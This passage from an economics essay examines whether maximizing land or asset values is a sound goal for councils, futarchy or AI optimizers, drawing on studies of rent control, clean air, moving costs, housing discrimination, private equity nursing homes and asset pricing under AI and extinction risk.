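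Some of that was simply a transfer. If decontrol raises the rent of an apartment from $600 to $1,000 a month, the tenant pays $4,800 more a year and the landlord receives it. At a discount rate of 5%, the property is worth $96,000 more, although the apartment is the same. Between 1994 and 1997, the median rent rose by 40% for tenants from formerly controlled homes and by 13% for tenants whose homes had never been controlled. Yearly resident turnover in formerly controlled homes also rose relative to other homes, by 4 percentage points in the first year and by about 10 within three more years. The state let some poor, elderly and disabled tenants keep their old rents for up to two years, but only about 3,000 of 21,000 tenants applied.

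Most of the $2.0 billion had another source, however. Autor and colleagues attribute only $300 million to the direct effect on formerly controlled homes, and the other $1.7 billion to neighborhoods becoming more desirable. Owners of homes that had never been controlled received $1.1 billion of this. Spending on building work roughly doubled, and a tenant who could afford to stay presumably enjoyed the better-kept streets. (The price data cover houses and condominiums but not apartment blocks, where the transfer may have been larger.)

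Still, all the building work of that decade cost less than a quarter of the added value, and Autor and colleagues think that changes in who lived where mattered more. Richer tenants replaced poorer ones, and people pay more to live near richer neighbors. Cambridge's landowners gained, but the poorer tenants moved elsewhere, and Cambridge's total would not include any effect they had on property values there.

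Rent control was also a clumsy way to help the poor, because nothing reserved the cheap homes for them. For example, the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick, a tenant in a rent-controlled apartment, obtained a settlement of more than $30,000 from his landlord for charging more than the legal rent. Ending rent control may have been right, but the rise in property values can't establish that, because measuring the benefit that way counts tenants' higher rents as a gain.

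### Who pays for cleaner air?

Tenants can lose even from an improvement that everyone likes. The Regulatory Review's *The Clean Air Act and the Poor* notes that a tenant is worse off if the rent rises by more than the cleaner air is worth to them. A tenant who values it at $30 a month and whose rent rises by $50 either loses $20 a month or has to move.

Economists disagree about how much rents rise. *The distributional effects of pollution regulations* (Grainger, 2012) studied the fall in particulates that followed a 1990 amendment to the US Clean Air Act. In percentage terms, rents rose about half as much as the value of owner-occupied homes, and differences in income between tenants and owners explained little of the gap. This suggests landlords captured about half the benefit and tenants kept the rest.

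Sullivan (2017), in *Residential Sorting and the Incidence of Local Public Goods*, found a worse outcome for tenants in Los Angeles. California's electricity crisis of 2000 disrupted the local market for pollution permits, and firms quickly installed equipment to cut their emissions. Sullivan used a wind model to identify the neighborhoods that benefited, whereas most earlier studies had drawn circles around polluters or air monitors. Rents rose about as much as house prices. About 9% of households with incomes below $30,000 left the area because of the improvement, and few poor households owned homes that could gain value. In Sullivan's model, poorer people leave a cleaner neighborhood only if they value the change much less than their richer neighbors do.

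Tenants may also care less about air quality than owners, for reasons other than income. Lopez and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Air Pollution and Rent Prices*, studied wildfire smoke that drifted over Las Vegas. An increase of one standard deviation in fine particles reduced rents by about 2.4% and house prices by more than three times as much. They attribute the difference mainly to age, because tenants were younger than owners and rents responded more strongly in communities reserved for people over 55. If so, a small rise in rents after an improvement may mean that tenants place little value on it rather than that they are getting a bargain.

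Sullivan's measure of exposure is the most careful of the three, but it covers one city and one unusual event. On the present evidence, landlords capture at least half, and possibly all, of the value of cleaner air in rented homes. A land-value optimizer would count all of that value, however it was divided between landlords and tenants.

### Posner, Dworkin and the book

Decontrol in Cambridge and cleaner air in Los Angeles both raised the dollar value of property while making some people worse off. Around 1980, two American legal scholars argued over whether a society should want that kind of increase for its own sake. Richard Posner proposed that judges maximize society's wealth, which he defined as the dollar value of everything in it. A thing's value was what people would pay for it or, if they owned it, what they would accept to give it up. This measure includes consumer surplus, so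 Posner's goal was broader than any valuation target and would have covered many goods that asset prices leave out.

Posner preferred wealth to happiness as a goal partly because people who want to become rich in a market generally have to supply things that others want. If wealth were the goal, the pleasure someone takes in hurting others would count only if they first bought the victims' consent. But Posner accepted that only desires backed by money would count. People who can't support themselves, including those born with severe disabilities, would have no claim on society's resources unless somebody with money happened to care about them.

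Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, objected to wealth maximization with an example. Derek is poor and sick, and a book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2, but only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it, on the off chance of reading it someday. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without paying Derek anything. Society's wealth has risen by $1, because the book now belongs to the person who would pay more for it. Dworkin could see no way in which the society was better off. He argued that if wealth is good only as a means to something else, defenders of maximizing it must say what that is and show that maximizing wealth brings it about.

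In *The Value of Wealth* (1980), Posner replied to Dworkin and another critic, Anthony Kronman. In a further article that year, he appealed to consent, arguing that most people would agree in advance to rules that increase total wealth because they can expect to gain from them over a lifetime. Those who lose would then have no complaint, like someone who buys a losing lottery ticket. Dworkin answered that people who would have agreed to something have not actually agreed to it. His answer seems right for the cases above, because Norwegians who were children in 1993 had no say in the prices they would face, and most voters in Cambridge opposed the change. Posner later gave up the claim that wealth maximization could be a complete ethical theory and defended it on more practical grounds.

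Dworkin's objection is stronger against a target made of asset prices, because such a target ignores even what Derek would accept for his book. The objection is weaker if the target is used as a rough means to welfare, which is how Hanson defends his. That defense depends on how often asset prices rise while people like Derek lose, and on whether anyone compensates them.

### Could the winners pay?

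In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that many economists still use. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Amartya could pay Derek $2 for the book and still be $1 better off, so the tyrant's order passes.

A price rise that reflects no real improvement fails even this test. The retiree could compensate the young couple only by returning the whole $100,000, which would leave her with no gain. The same is true of the part of Cambridge's $2.0 billion that came from charging higher rents for the same homes. The test is therefore stricter than a valuation target. The better-kept streets of Cambridge might pass it, since they were worth more than they cost, and owners could perhaps have paid the displaced tenants out of the difference.

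But the owners did not pay them. The test requires only that compensation be possible, and Derek can't buy his medicine with a payment he never receives. If Amartya does pay, the two have made a sale that leaves both better off, and we don't need a theory about total wealth to see that.

The more serious reply is that governments can redistribute afterwards through taxes. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that this is usually the cheaper way to help the poor. A legal rule that favors poor people discourages work much as an income tax does, and it also distorts whatever the rule governs. Rent control is a good example, since it gave landlords little reason to make repairs. On this view, an optimizer should make the total as large as possible and leave its division to the tax system. (Another option is to give poorer people's gains more weight in the target itself.)

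This is a good argument where the tax system does compensate people, but it is hard to compensate them correctly for changes in asset prices. A tax on paper gains would charge the neighbor who never moved and gained nothing. A tax on sales would reach the retiree, but it would also charge a family that sold one expensive house to buy another. To find out who gained and who lost, a government would have to track purchases and debts as well as sales, as Norway's records allow. It would also have to be willing to do this, and people who have just become richer usually have more political influence than people who have just been priced out.

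Maximizing asset prices might also discourage compensation for people who lose. Suppose a town with 1,000 houses taxes each owner $1,000 a year and gives the money to tenants made worse off by its policies. At a discount rate of 5%, the tax lowers the price of each house by up to $20,000, and the town's score by up to $20 million. A council that maximized land value would have a reason to reject the tax, and an AI system with the same goal would have a reason to advise against it.

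## What happens to people who cannot leave?

Hanson's case for land value depends on people leaving places that treat them badly, and Brueckner's theorem assumes that they can do so at no cost. In practice, a family that moves can use up its savings, lose a job and leave relatives behind, and some people can't move at all.

### Two towns and a factory

Suppose Ashby and Birley each have 1,000 identical houses that sell for $300,000. Moving from one town to the other costs a household $20,000 in fees, lost work and the trouble of starting again. Ashby's council then permits a factory whose noise is as bad for each household as losing $15,000. Nobody leaves, because the $20,000 cost of moving is greater than the $15,000 harm from the noise.

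House prices in Ashby need not fall either. Suppose a young couple who grew up there want to buy a house from a retiree. A quiet house in Birley would cost them $320,000, including the move. They would therefore pay up to $305,000 for a noisy house in Ashby, and the old price of $300,000 is still acceptable to them. For a harm h and a moving cost m:

smallest fall in price that stops residents from leaving = h − m (or zero, if m is larger than h)

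If the factory brings Ashby's landowners even $1 million, a council that maximizes land value could approve it even though it costs residents $15 million. If the council later permits a second, equally loud factory, the total harm is $30,000 per household, and prices must fall by at least $10,000. The council can therefore harm each household by up to the moving cost before prices have to fall.

Newcomers can make prices respond sooner. A family arriving from far away has to pay to move whichever town it picks, so it will choose Ashby only if houses there are $15,000 cheaper. If enough of Ashby's buyers are newcomers, every house in town loses $15,000 in value, and the council has a reason to refuse the factory even though no resident could afford to leave.

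Using land prices as the target protects residents only from harms that newcomers would also mind. If Ashby closes its kidney clinic, the patients who depend on it may be too ill to move, while healthy young buyers hardly care. Land prices then barely change, although the closure may shorten the patients' lives.

### Moving costs and the price of clean air

Economists usually infer the value of clean air from differences in house prices and wages between places, assuming that people move freely. *Migration and hedonic valuation* (Bayer, Keohane and Timmins, 2009) drops that assumption. It models how American households chose among metropolitan areas in 1990 and 2000, and uses people's tendency to stay near where they were born to estimate the cost of moving. Because local pollution often accompanies a strong local economy, the paper relies on the pollution that drifted into each area from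 distant sources.

In their model, which accounts for moving costs, the median household would pay $149 to $185 (in early-1980s dollars) to reduce particulates by one microgram per cubic meter of air. This was about three times the usual method's estimate from the same data. Moving costs may therefore explain part of Sullivan's puzzle about why buyers seem to pay too little for clean air.

If prices reflected only a third of the benefit, a clean-up worth $3 million to residents would raise land values by $1 million. A council that maximized land value would reject the clean-up if it cost $2 million. But the threefold gap applies only to moves between metropolitan areas. A family that moves across town can keep its jobs and friends, so the gap within a city is probably smaller. The estimate also depends on how good a proxy birthplace is for what keeps people in a place.

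### Homes that landlords don't offer

Some people can afford to move but can't get a landlord to answer them. For *Housing Discrimination and Pollution Exposures in the United States* (2020), Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins ran an experiment in 19 ZIP codes drawn at random from those near major industrial polluters. They sent three inquiries about each of 2,918 homes listed for rent online, using names that Americans tend to perceive as white, African American or Hispanic. The inquiries went out on different days in random order. They counted an inquiry as successful if a reply within a week confirmed that the home was available.

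In the least polluted quarter of each ZIP code's listings, inquiries under minority names were 41% less likely to succeed than inquiries under white names. The gap was 29% in the middle half, and there was no clear gap in the most polluted quarter. The gap was largest for the names of African American men, at 72% in the least polluted quarter. It widened when the researchers sent a second round of inquiries.

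Home buyers may face something similar. In *Sorting or Steering*, Christensen and Timmins (2022) used data from 28 American cities and found that real estate agents steered minority testers posing as buyers toward neighborhoods with more pollution, more assaults and weaker schools. The study drew a comment, *The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque*, and Christensen and Timmins published a response, so the rental experiment is the safer evidence.

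Discrimination also distorts the prices that an optimizer would rely on. When landlords ignore some people who want cleaner air, those people's bids don't affect rents in clean areas. They compete for homes in polluted areas instead, which pushes up rents there. Both effects narrow the rent gap between clean and polluted areas, so cleaning the air appears less valuable than it is. Christensen and Timmins likewise argue in *The Damages and Distortions from Discrimination in the Rental Housing Market*, a study of five cities, that discrimination keeps people from living where they would prefer, so their addresses don't reliably show what they want.

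A land-value target would give a council only a weak reason to stop landlords from discriminating against minority tenants. A landlord who turns away a willing tenant usually loses money, which counts against discrimination. But if other tenants will pay extra to avoid minority neighbors, the landlord gains by discriminating, and that gain would count as an improvement under the target.

### Nursing homes under private equity

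People can depend on a provider as much as on a place. Nursing home patients are often too frail to compare homes or to move once there. In the United States, the government provides about 75% of the average home's revenue, at daily rates that mostly don't depend on the quality of care. A home can therefore cut back on care without losing much income.

Private equity funds have strong reasons to raise a nursing home's market value. They buy companies mostly with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years, and their managers typically keep 20% of the profit. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines 1,674 American nursing homes that such funds bought in 128 deals. It compares them only with other for-profit homes, so the results reflect the effect of a stronger profit motive rather than of having one at all.

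Their data covered 4.2 million short stays paid for by Medicare, the government's insurance program for older people. About one patient in six died during the stay or within 90 days of it. In the simplest comparison, private equity purchases raised a home's death rate by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, relative to other homes in the same market. But the homes also began admitting healthier patients afterward, which would have hidden some of the harm.

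Gupta and colleagues dealt with this by using distance. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, and the typical patient in the study went 4.8 miles. Among patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of those who lived relatively far away. The two groups were alike in age, sex and measured health. If the death rate were 0.4 points higher in the closer group, the extra deaths would have to come from the additional 20% of patients who went to a private equity home, so the effect of going to one would be:

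0.4 points / 0.20 = 2 points

The actual calculation adjusts for each home, market and year, and also gives about 2 percentage points, an increase of 11%. Over twelve years, this implies about 22,500 additional deaths. Medicare's bill per stay also rose by 8%, so the government paid more for worse results. (In the simple comparison, bills fell by 1% to 3%, presumably because the patients were healthier.)

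Gupta and colleagues think the harm fell mainly on patients who were least able to judge the quality of a home. Patients most willing to go to a private equity home were harmed most, while those most reluctant did no worse there, and possibly slightly better. Deaths rose by a larger percentage among relatively healthy patients than among very sick ones. The healthier patients depend more on nursing assistants, who help people wash, move and use the toilet, and these homes cut assistants' hours by about 3% while hiring more registered nurses.

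The cause of the extra deaths is less clear. Gupta and colleagues calculate from earlier research on staffing that the loss of staff hours would raise the death rate by about 0.25 percentage points, only an eighth of the effect they found. Debt may have contributed, since the homes' interest payments more than tripled. When the Carlyle Group bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare for $6.3 billion in 2007, it borrowed about three-quarters of the price. Four years later it sold the chain's real estate for $6.1 billion, and the homes had to start paying rent. The chain went bankrupt in 2018. Investors can therefore profit from a nursing home's real estate even if the home fails.

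Funds also choose which homes to buy, and the study can't fully correct for that. Gupta and colleagues add that owners with such strong incentives might serve patients well if the government paid for good outcomes.

### When patients have alternatives

Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026), in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, tested more directly whether alternatives protect patients. They compared 1,001 homes that private equity had bought with similar for-profit homes, and grouped them by how much competition they faced within about 10 kilometers. The new owners spent $2.08 (3.4%) more per patient per day on staff where competition was strongest, but no more than before where it was weaker. The difference also appeared among homes bought in the same deal, which makes it unlikely that funds had simply picked better homes in competitive areas.

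After the government began rating nursing homes from one to five stars in December 2008, low-rated homes lost customers. Private equity homes responded more than others, spending about $45,000 more a year on staff at a typical home. Strong incentives therefore seem to help patients when they can compare homes and go elsewhere, and to harm them otherwise.

One result in the earlier study fits this account poorly. Gupta and colleagues found a much larger increase in deaths in urban counties, where patients presumably have more homes to choose from. Gandhi and colleagues mainly measured staffing rather than deaths, so the two studies don't settle whether competition saves lives.

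Other studies mostly agree that care got worse, though not in every respect. Casalino and colleagues (2021) followed permanent nursing home residents, comparing 302 private equity homes with 9,562 other for-profit homes. According to HealthExec, emergency visits and hospital admissions rose and costs increased by 3.9%, but severe pain and pressure ulcers were no more common. *Care or Profit?* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve studies and associated private equity with more hospital stays and deaths, but also with improvements in some care processes.

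Investors who own only the buildings may do less harm. *REIT Investment in US Skilled Nursing Facilities and the Quality and Cost* (Unruh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines property trusts, which buy real estate and collect rent. After such a trust invested in a nursing facility, 11% fewer patients went home, but deaths and Medicare's costs did not clearly change.

Emergency patients have even less chance to compare providers. Applied Radiology's *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality* (2025) reports that deaths among Medicare patients rose after private equity firms bought 49 hospitals, probably because of staffing cuts.

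### Others who can't leave

Prisoners can't choose a different prison when the food gets worse. If a private prison receives a fixed fee for each prisoner, spending $2 less a day on each prisoner's food adds $730 a year to its profit per bed. At a discount rate of 5%, that makes the prison worth $14,600 more per bed. Only the government can take its business elsewhere, and it may not know or care about the food.

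Children cannot leave on their own, so they depend on their parents to move them. This works well for things parents notice and value, such as a school's test scores, and less well for things they may not notice, such as asbestos in the school's walls. It doesn't work at all when a child needs to get away from the parents.

People whom no other country will admit are like Ashby's residents with an unlimited moving cost. Their government could treat them very badly without any of them leaving, and land prices might stay high if wealthier residents or foreign investors kept buying. Their government can't fix this alone, because their ability to leave depends on other countries' immigration laws.

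A farm animal can neither leave nor bid. If smaller cages let a farm keep more hens, the cages raise the farm's value unless enough shoppers will pay more for eggs from hens with more room. Shoppers can in effect leave on the hens' behalf by buying other eggs, but they don't experience the cages and have only a label to judge by.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson could answer that a good target would make leaving easier. His "liberal" measure, the sale value of everything people could take away, already falls when a government imposes exit taxes. A government that wants to attract newcomers also has a reason to let people leave, since few people would buy a house in a country that might trap them.

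This reply fails in the Ashby example. Suppose that after the factory opens, the council halves the cost of moving, to $10,000. Residents will then leave unless houses become at least $5,000 cheaper. If prices fall by exactly that much, the total sale value of the town's houses falls by $5 million, although residents are better off. A council scored on that total would therefore prefer to keep moving costs high.

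In *What Is Liberal Futarchy?*, Hanson asks whether the measure should also include the cost of moving and starting again elsewhere, but doesn't decide. In this example it clearly should. Subtracting the cost of the move gives $300,000 − $20,000 = $280,000 for each household before the change and $295,000 − $10,000 = $285,000 after it. The council now gains by making it easier to leave. If moving were free, the score would be $285,000 with the factory and $300,000 without it, so the factory would count as a loss of $15,000. But somebody would have to estimate the moving costs, and the largest part of them may be the loss of friends and family, which has no market price.

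Leaving a home recently became harder for many American owners, and house prices rose. Most American mortgages have a fixed interest rate that owners lose when they move. A family that owes $300,000 at 3% pays $9,000 a year in interest, but if rates rise to 7%, borrowing the same amount for a new house costs $21,000 a year. In *The Lock-In Effect of Rising Mortgage Rates*, Batzer, Coste and colleagues (2024) estimate that each percentage point by which market rates exceeded an owner's rate made that owner 18.1% less likely to sell. They estimate that this prevented 1.72 million sales between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2024, and made house prices 7.0% higher than they would otherwise have been.

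An owner who stays neither sells a house nor buys another, so it isn't obvious that prices should rise. MBA Newslink's *Did Mortgages With Locked-in Low Rates Lead to Rising House Prices?* describes research by the Harvard economists Katz and Minton, who attribute the rise in prices to fewer people leaving the local housing market. They found a much larger effect on prices where builders could not easily add houses. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Mortgage Lock-In Is Quietly Pushing Up House Prices* reports that sales of existing homes fell by roughly 40% while inflation-adjusted prices stayed about the same.

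These owners were free to move, but they stayed to keep an unusually good loan, and no government had intended to hold them in place. By these estimates, a rule letting owners take their mortgages with them would make moving easier and lower house prices. A government judged on the sale value of homes would therefore have a reason to oppose the rule.

Hanson's measure also gives the least weight to people who own the least. A tenant without savings adds nothing to the total, whether or not she can leave. Hanson suggests that a government might estimate the value of the skills and reputation that people take with them when they leave. This would add some value for a young tenant with a trade, but very little for a nursing home patient with dementia.

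## Can asset values rise because the future looks worse for people?

In the examples so far, asset values rose at the expense of somebody whose interests the price didn't reflect, such as a tenant, a visitor or a patient. But total asset value can also rise when people are identical, own equal shares of everything and expect to become poorer. This can happen without anyone lying, cornering a market or misunderstanding what they are buying.

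### One orchard for everybody

In 1978 the economist Robert Lucas described an economy so simple that a short formula gives its asset prices. All income comes from an orchard. Nobody can plant more trees, and the fruit can't be stored. Since people are identical and own equal shares of the orchard, one consumer can represent them all. This consumer eats the whole crop every year, c₀ this year and c_t in year t.

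Economists often write the welfare from eating c units of fruit as c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra fruit loses its value as people have more of it. A little more fruit adds 1/c^γ to welfare per unit. If γ is 2, somebody who eats 0.8 units values a little more fruit 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as much as somebody who eats 1 unit. People also care somewhat less about later years, so each year's welfare counts β times as much as the previous year's.

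Buying a unit of fruit for year t costs the consumer some welfare now and adds some later. The two balance when the unit costs β^t(c₀/c_t)^γ units of today's fruit. The price of the orchard is the price of all its future crops:

price = Σ β^t (c₀/c_t)^γ c_t = c₀^γ Σ β^t c_t^(1−γ)

Future welfare is Σ β^t c_t^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which contains the same sum. Therefore:

price = (1−γ) c₀^γ × future welfare

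If future crops are uncertain, the equation holds for expected welfare. This year's crop is already fixed, so only a change in expected future welfare can change the price. When γ is above 1, the factor (1−γ) is negative, so the orchard's price rises as expected future welfare falls.

Suppose β is 0.96, γ is 2 and this year's crop is 1. If every future crop will also be 1, the orchard costs 24 units of fruit. If people learn that every crop from next year on will be only 0.8, the price rises to 30. The orchard will yield 20% less fruit, but hungrier people will value each piece about 56% more, so the price is 0.8 × 1.56, or about 1.25, times as high.

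The price rises because people who expect lean years want to save for them, and shares in the orchard are the only way to save. Everybody wants to buy and nobody wants to sell, so the price climbs until people are content with the shares they have. Their shares are then worth 25% more, but people will be just as hungry in the lean years because the higher price doesn't move any fruit into them.

It matters here that fruit doesn't keep. In this example, a unit of fruit next year costs 1.5 units today, which nobody would pay if they could put fruit in a cellar. But a slow decline has the same effect at ordinary interest rates:

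| Yearly growth of the crop | Yearly interest rate | Price of the orchard | Future welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2% | 8.4% | 16.0 | −16.0 |
| +1% | 6.3% | 19.2 | −19.2 |
| 0% | 4.2% | 24.0 | −24.0 |
| −1% | 2.1% | 32.0 | −32.0 |

When γ is above 1, the formula makes welfare negative, but only the comparison between futures matters. An optimizer that maximized the total value of assets would reject a free research program that raised growth from 0% to 1%, because the orchard would lose a fifth of its value.

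This problem does not arise with the share price of a single small firm. If the firm starts growing by 1% a year while the rest of the economy stands still, its shares rise from 24 to about 32 times its yearly profit, because its growth doesn't affect the interest rate. If every firm starts growing at that rate, the interest rate rises and all their shares fall to 19.2 times profit. Counting all assets removes the reward for taking customers from competitors, but it also creates this problem.

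### The date of measurement

Once the crop falls to 0.8 and stays there, the price drops from 30 to 19.2, because people have less fruit to bid with and no longer expect things to get worse. An optimizer judged on prices after the bad years begin would therefore try to prevent those years.

Futarchy measures results after a delay, but the delay would have to be long. With growth of 1% a year, the orchard's price starts at 19.2 and takes 23 years to exceed 24, its price without growth. Buterin's bailout example uses a ten-year delay, and an optimizer judged on the price at that point would still reject the research program.

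A known measurement date also gives the optimizer a reason to time production badly. Suppose it can have the trees picked so hard that the crop is 1.25 in the year of measurement and 0.8 in every later year. People then have plenty of fruit to bid with and want to save for the lean years, so the price reaches 46.9, almost twice its usual level.

### Which case describes real markets?

This reverses if γ is below 1. With γ at 0.5, the news of smaller crops lowers the price from 24 to about 21.5. If γ is exactly 1, the price stays at 24 whatever people expect. Whether bad news raises or lowers the price therefore depends on how strongly people want to even out their consumption over time.

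In this model, interest rates rise by about γ percentage points for each extra point of expected growth, so γ can be estimated from rates and growth forecasts. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) compared long-term, inflation-adjusted rates with professional growth forecasts from many countries. Its estimates of γ from changes in rates and forecasts range from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53. If γ is 0.53, bad news lowers asset prices, but only modestly, since a 20% cut in all future crops would reduce the price of the orchard by about 10%. But changes in the forecasts explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates, and forecast errors tend to push such estimates toward zero, so the true γ could well be higher.

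Evidence from borrowers suggests that γ is much higher. British lenders charge more once a mortgage passes certain thresholds, and the economist Michael Best and his colleagues measured how far homeowners cut their borrowing to stay below them. The homeowners were so reluctant to shift spending between years that the implied γ is about 10. In the orchard, a γ of 10 would make the price rise more than sevenfold on news of a 20% cut, which suggests that the simple model can't be right at that value. Chow and colleagues state the general condition backwards at one point, but they correctly conclude that Best's estimate would make share prices fall on news of faster growth. In an appendix to an earlier essay, they report that John Cochrane also thinks faster growth lowers share prices in practice. Wachter and Wachter use the borderline value of 1 in their model of the transition to an AI economy.

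The history of American wealth gives the pessimistic case some support. Silicon Continent's *r without g* reports estimates that aging, rising inequality and slowing growth increased the amount of assets Americans wanted to hold by 415% of GDP between 1950 and 2024, while the supply of assets grew by only 31% of GDP. Asset prices rose as a result. An optimizer judged on asset values would have been credited for the unwelcome slowdown in growth as well as for the welcome increase in lifespans.

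News about AI offers a more direct test. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases when forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier. If γ is 2, the simplest version of the paper's model implies that each release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made an extreme outcome less likely. On the first reading, investors saw better AI, expected to be poorer and paid more for safe assets, much like the people with the orchard.

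Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. In a model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The gains go to people who hold risky assets, and the people whose demand sets the price of bonds may end up with less. In an earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates rise instead because people compete to own wealth before AI arrives. The type of release seems to matter too. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that long-term rates fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

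In Andrews and Farboodi's data, neither the S&P 500 nor the chipmaker Nvidia's share price showed a clear pattern, and thirty releases are a small sample. The combined evidence doesn't establish whether γ is above or below 1 for the economy as a whole, so it's still unclear whether a higher total value of assets is good or bad news about growth.

### Shares that pay out when people lose their jobs

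People may also pay more for an asset because it does well in the future they fear most. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), that future is one in which AI takes over much of the work that households depend on for income. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, states that AI agents generated the whole paper apart from a preface and most of an appendix. Chen also warns in the preface that a proposition about blocking AI development is wrong as written. The error doesn't affect the share-price results discussed here.

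In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. The gains go to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the household can't buy. It can buy shares in listed AI companies, whose dividends roughly triple after a leap, while the dividends of other listed companies rise by 20%. With γ at 4, the household values an extra dollar about three times as much after a leap as before, so listed AI shares are a kind of insurance because they pay most when the household values money more.

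If the chance of a leap rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the price of AI shares rises from 10.4 to 26.5 times their dividends, and the price of other shares rises from 9.8 to 13.3 times theirs. Since AI companies pay 15% of all dividends at the start, the stock market rises by more than half, from about 9.9 to 15.3 times dividends. The household is worse off, because a loss of a quarter of its consumption has become ten times as likely.

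The rise in share prices is not bad news for everyone in the model, since the owners of private AI companies expect to gain. But share prices rise because of the household's fear, so policies that reduce that fear also lower prices. Chen finds that a promise to tax the winners after a leap and pay the household would lower the price of AI shares, because the household would need less insurance. An optimizer that maximized the value of listed shares would therefore have a reason to oppose the promise, even if keeping it cost nothing.

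It is doubtful that investors buy AI shares as insurance. Insurance normally costs money, so assets that pay off in bad times should earn less on average. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, found the opposite between January 2024 and April 2026. They ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed the growth of AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models. The most exposed fifth earned 0.6 percentage points a week more than the least exposed fifth, or well over 30% a year. This doesn't rule out the insurance explanation, because a run of good news about AI could produce high returns for a couple of years even on shares bought for protection. Borri and colleagues mention changing expectations as a possible cause, but the gap was still about 0.34 points a week when they left out the weeks of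 major model releases.

Chow and colleagues note that land values could also soar if AI can replace workers but not land. A family that lives on wages and rents its home would then earn less and pay more rent, while a target based on land values rose.

### Futures in which nobody collects

A share is worth nothing to investors if everybody is dead, so its price reflects only the payments they might live to collect. Prices therefore fall when extinction becomes more likely, but only by the value of the lost payments.

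In the orchard without growth, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction lowers the price by 2.4%, from 24 to 23.4, even though the risk adds up to almost 10% over a century. A firm that could raise its profits by 3% forever by running this risk would increase its market value, since 23.4 × 1.03 is slightly more than 24.

Prices also contain no information about how much people value being alive. They depend on what one more unit of fruit is worth, and that stays the same if we add a large constant to the welfare of every year in which people exist. The constant makes extinction far worse without changing any price. (The earlier equation between price and welfare therefore holds only if everyone survives.)

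The price also can't be used to tell a disaster from a boom. A 1% yearly chance of extinction, which gives humanity about a 37% chance of surviving a century, lowers the price of the orchard to 19.2, and so does an extra 1% of growth a year. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, likewise observes that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on asset prices, because people have little reason to save for either.

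In Chen's model, an optimizer could choose a policy that risks extinction. Suppose one policy gives a 0.1% yearly chance of an AI leap that everyone survives. Another gives a 1% yearly chance of a leap, and one leap in five kills everybody. Chen points out that the risk of extinction makes shares cheaper than they would be if all leaps were safe, but the stock market is still worth about 13.3 times dividends under the second policy and only 9.9 times under the first. The optimizer would accept a 0.2% yearly chance of extinction because people's fear of losing their income in a leap they survive makes shares so valuable.

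These calculations assume that prices reflect the true odds, but traders have little reason to correct prices that don't, because nobody can collect on a correct bet on extinction as they could on a bankruptcy. A person who expects the world to end can still borrow and spend more now, which should push interest rates up. Chow and colleagues cite evidence that people's plans do depend on how long they expect to live. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But one pessimist's borrowing hardly changes an economy's interest rate, and lenders may refuse the loan.

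Market prices can reflect the risk of smaller catastrophes more easily, because some investors would survive to collect their returns. Chow and colleagues mention a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which shares fell further for companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles. Andrews and Farboodi also found a way to separate the effect of extinction risk on prices from the effect of other news. If extinction becomes more likely, two bonds that mature on the same day should lose the same fraction of their value, so their relative price should not change. But around AI releases, the relative price of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds changed at long maturities, so beliefs about extreme outcomes can't be the only reason that interest rates fell.

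### Rent in the year 2126

People who aren't born yet can't bid, and today's buyers discount whatever they expect those people to pay. At a 5% annual discount rate, a benefit worth $1 million in a hundred years adds about $7,600 to today's price, and the same benefit in two hundred years adds about $58. This is Hanson's main reason for not relying on asset values alone.

House prices in Britain and Singapore suggest that buyers look further ahead than a discount rate of 5% implies. Many homes there are sold on leases of 99 to 999 years, after which the property returns to the landowner. Others are freeholds, which last forever. The difference in price between a freehold and a 100-year lease on an identical home is what buyers pay for everything after year 100. With constant rents and a discount rate of 5%, that difference should be less than 1% of the freehold's price. In 2015 the economists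 Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel reported that it was more than 10%. After allowing for some growth in rents, they put the discount rate for payments a century away below 2.6%. Very long leases sold for about as much as freeholds, so buyers were probably not just avoiding leases.

This supports using land values as a target, since a council that ruined a district for the 22nd century would somewhat lower land prices today. At 2.6%, $1 million due in a hundred years is worth about $77,000 now, ten times as much as at 5%, but $1 million due in two hundred years is worth only about $5,900. The evidence also concerns homes, which usually stay useful for a long time. It doesn't show that buyers pay attention to slow harms they know little about, or that they would count any harm to later generations that leaves the rent unchanged.

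### Prices set by AI buyers and owners

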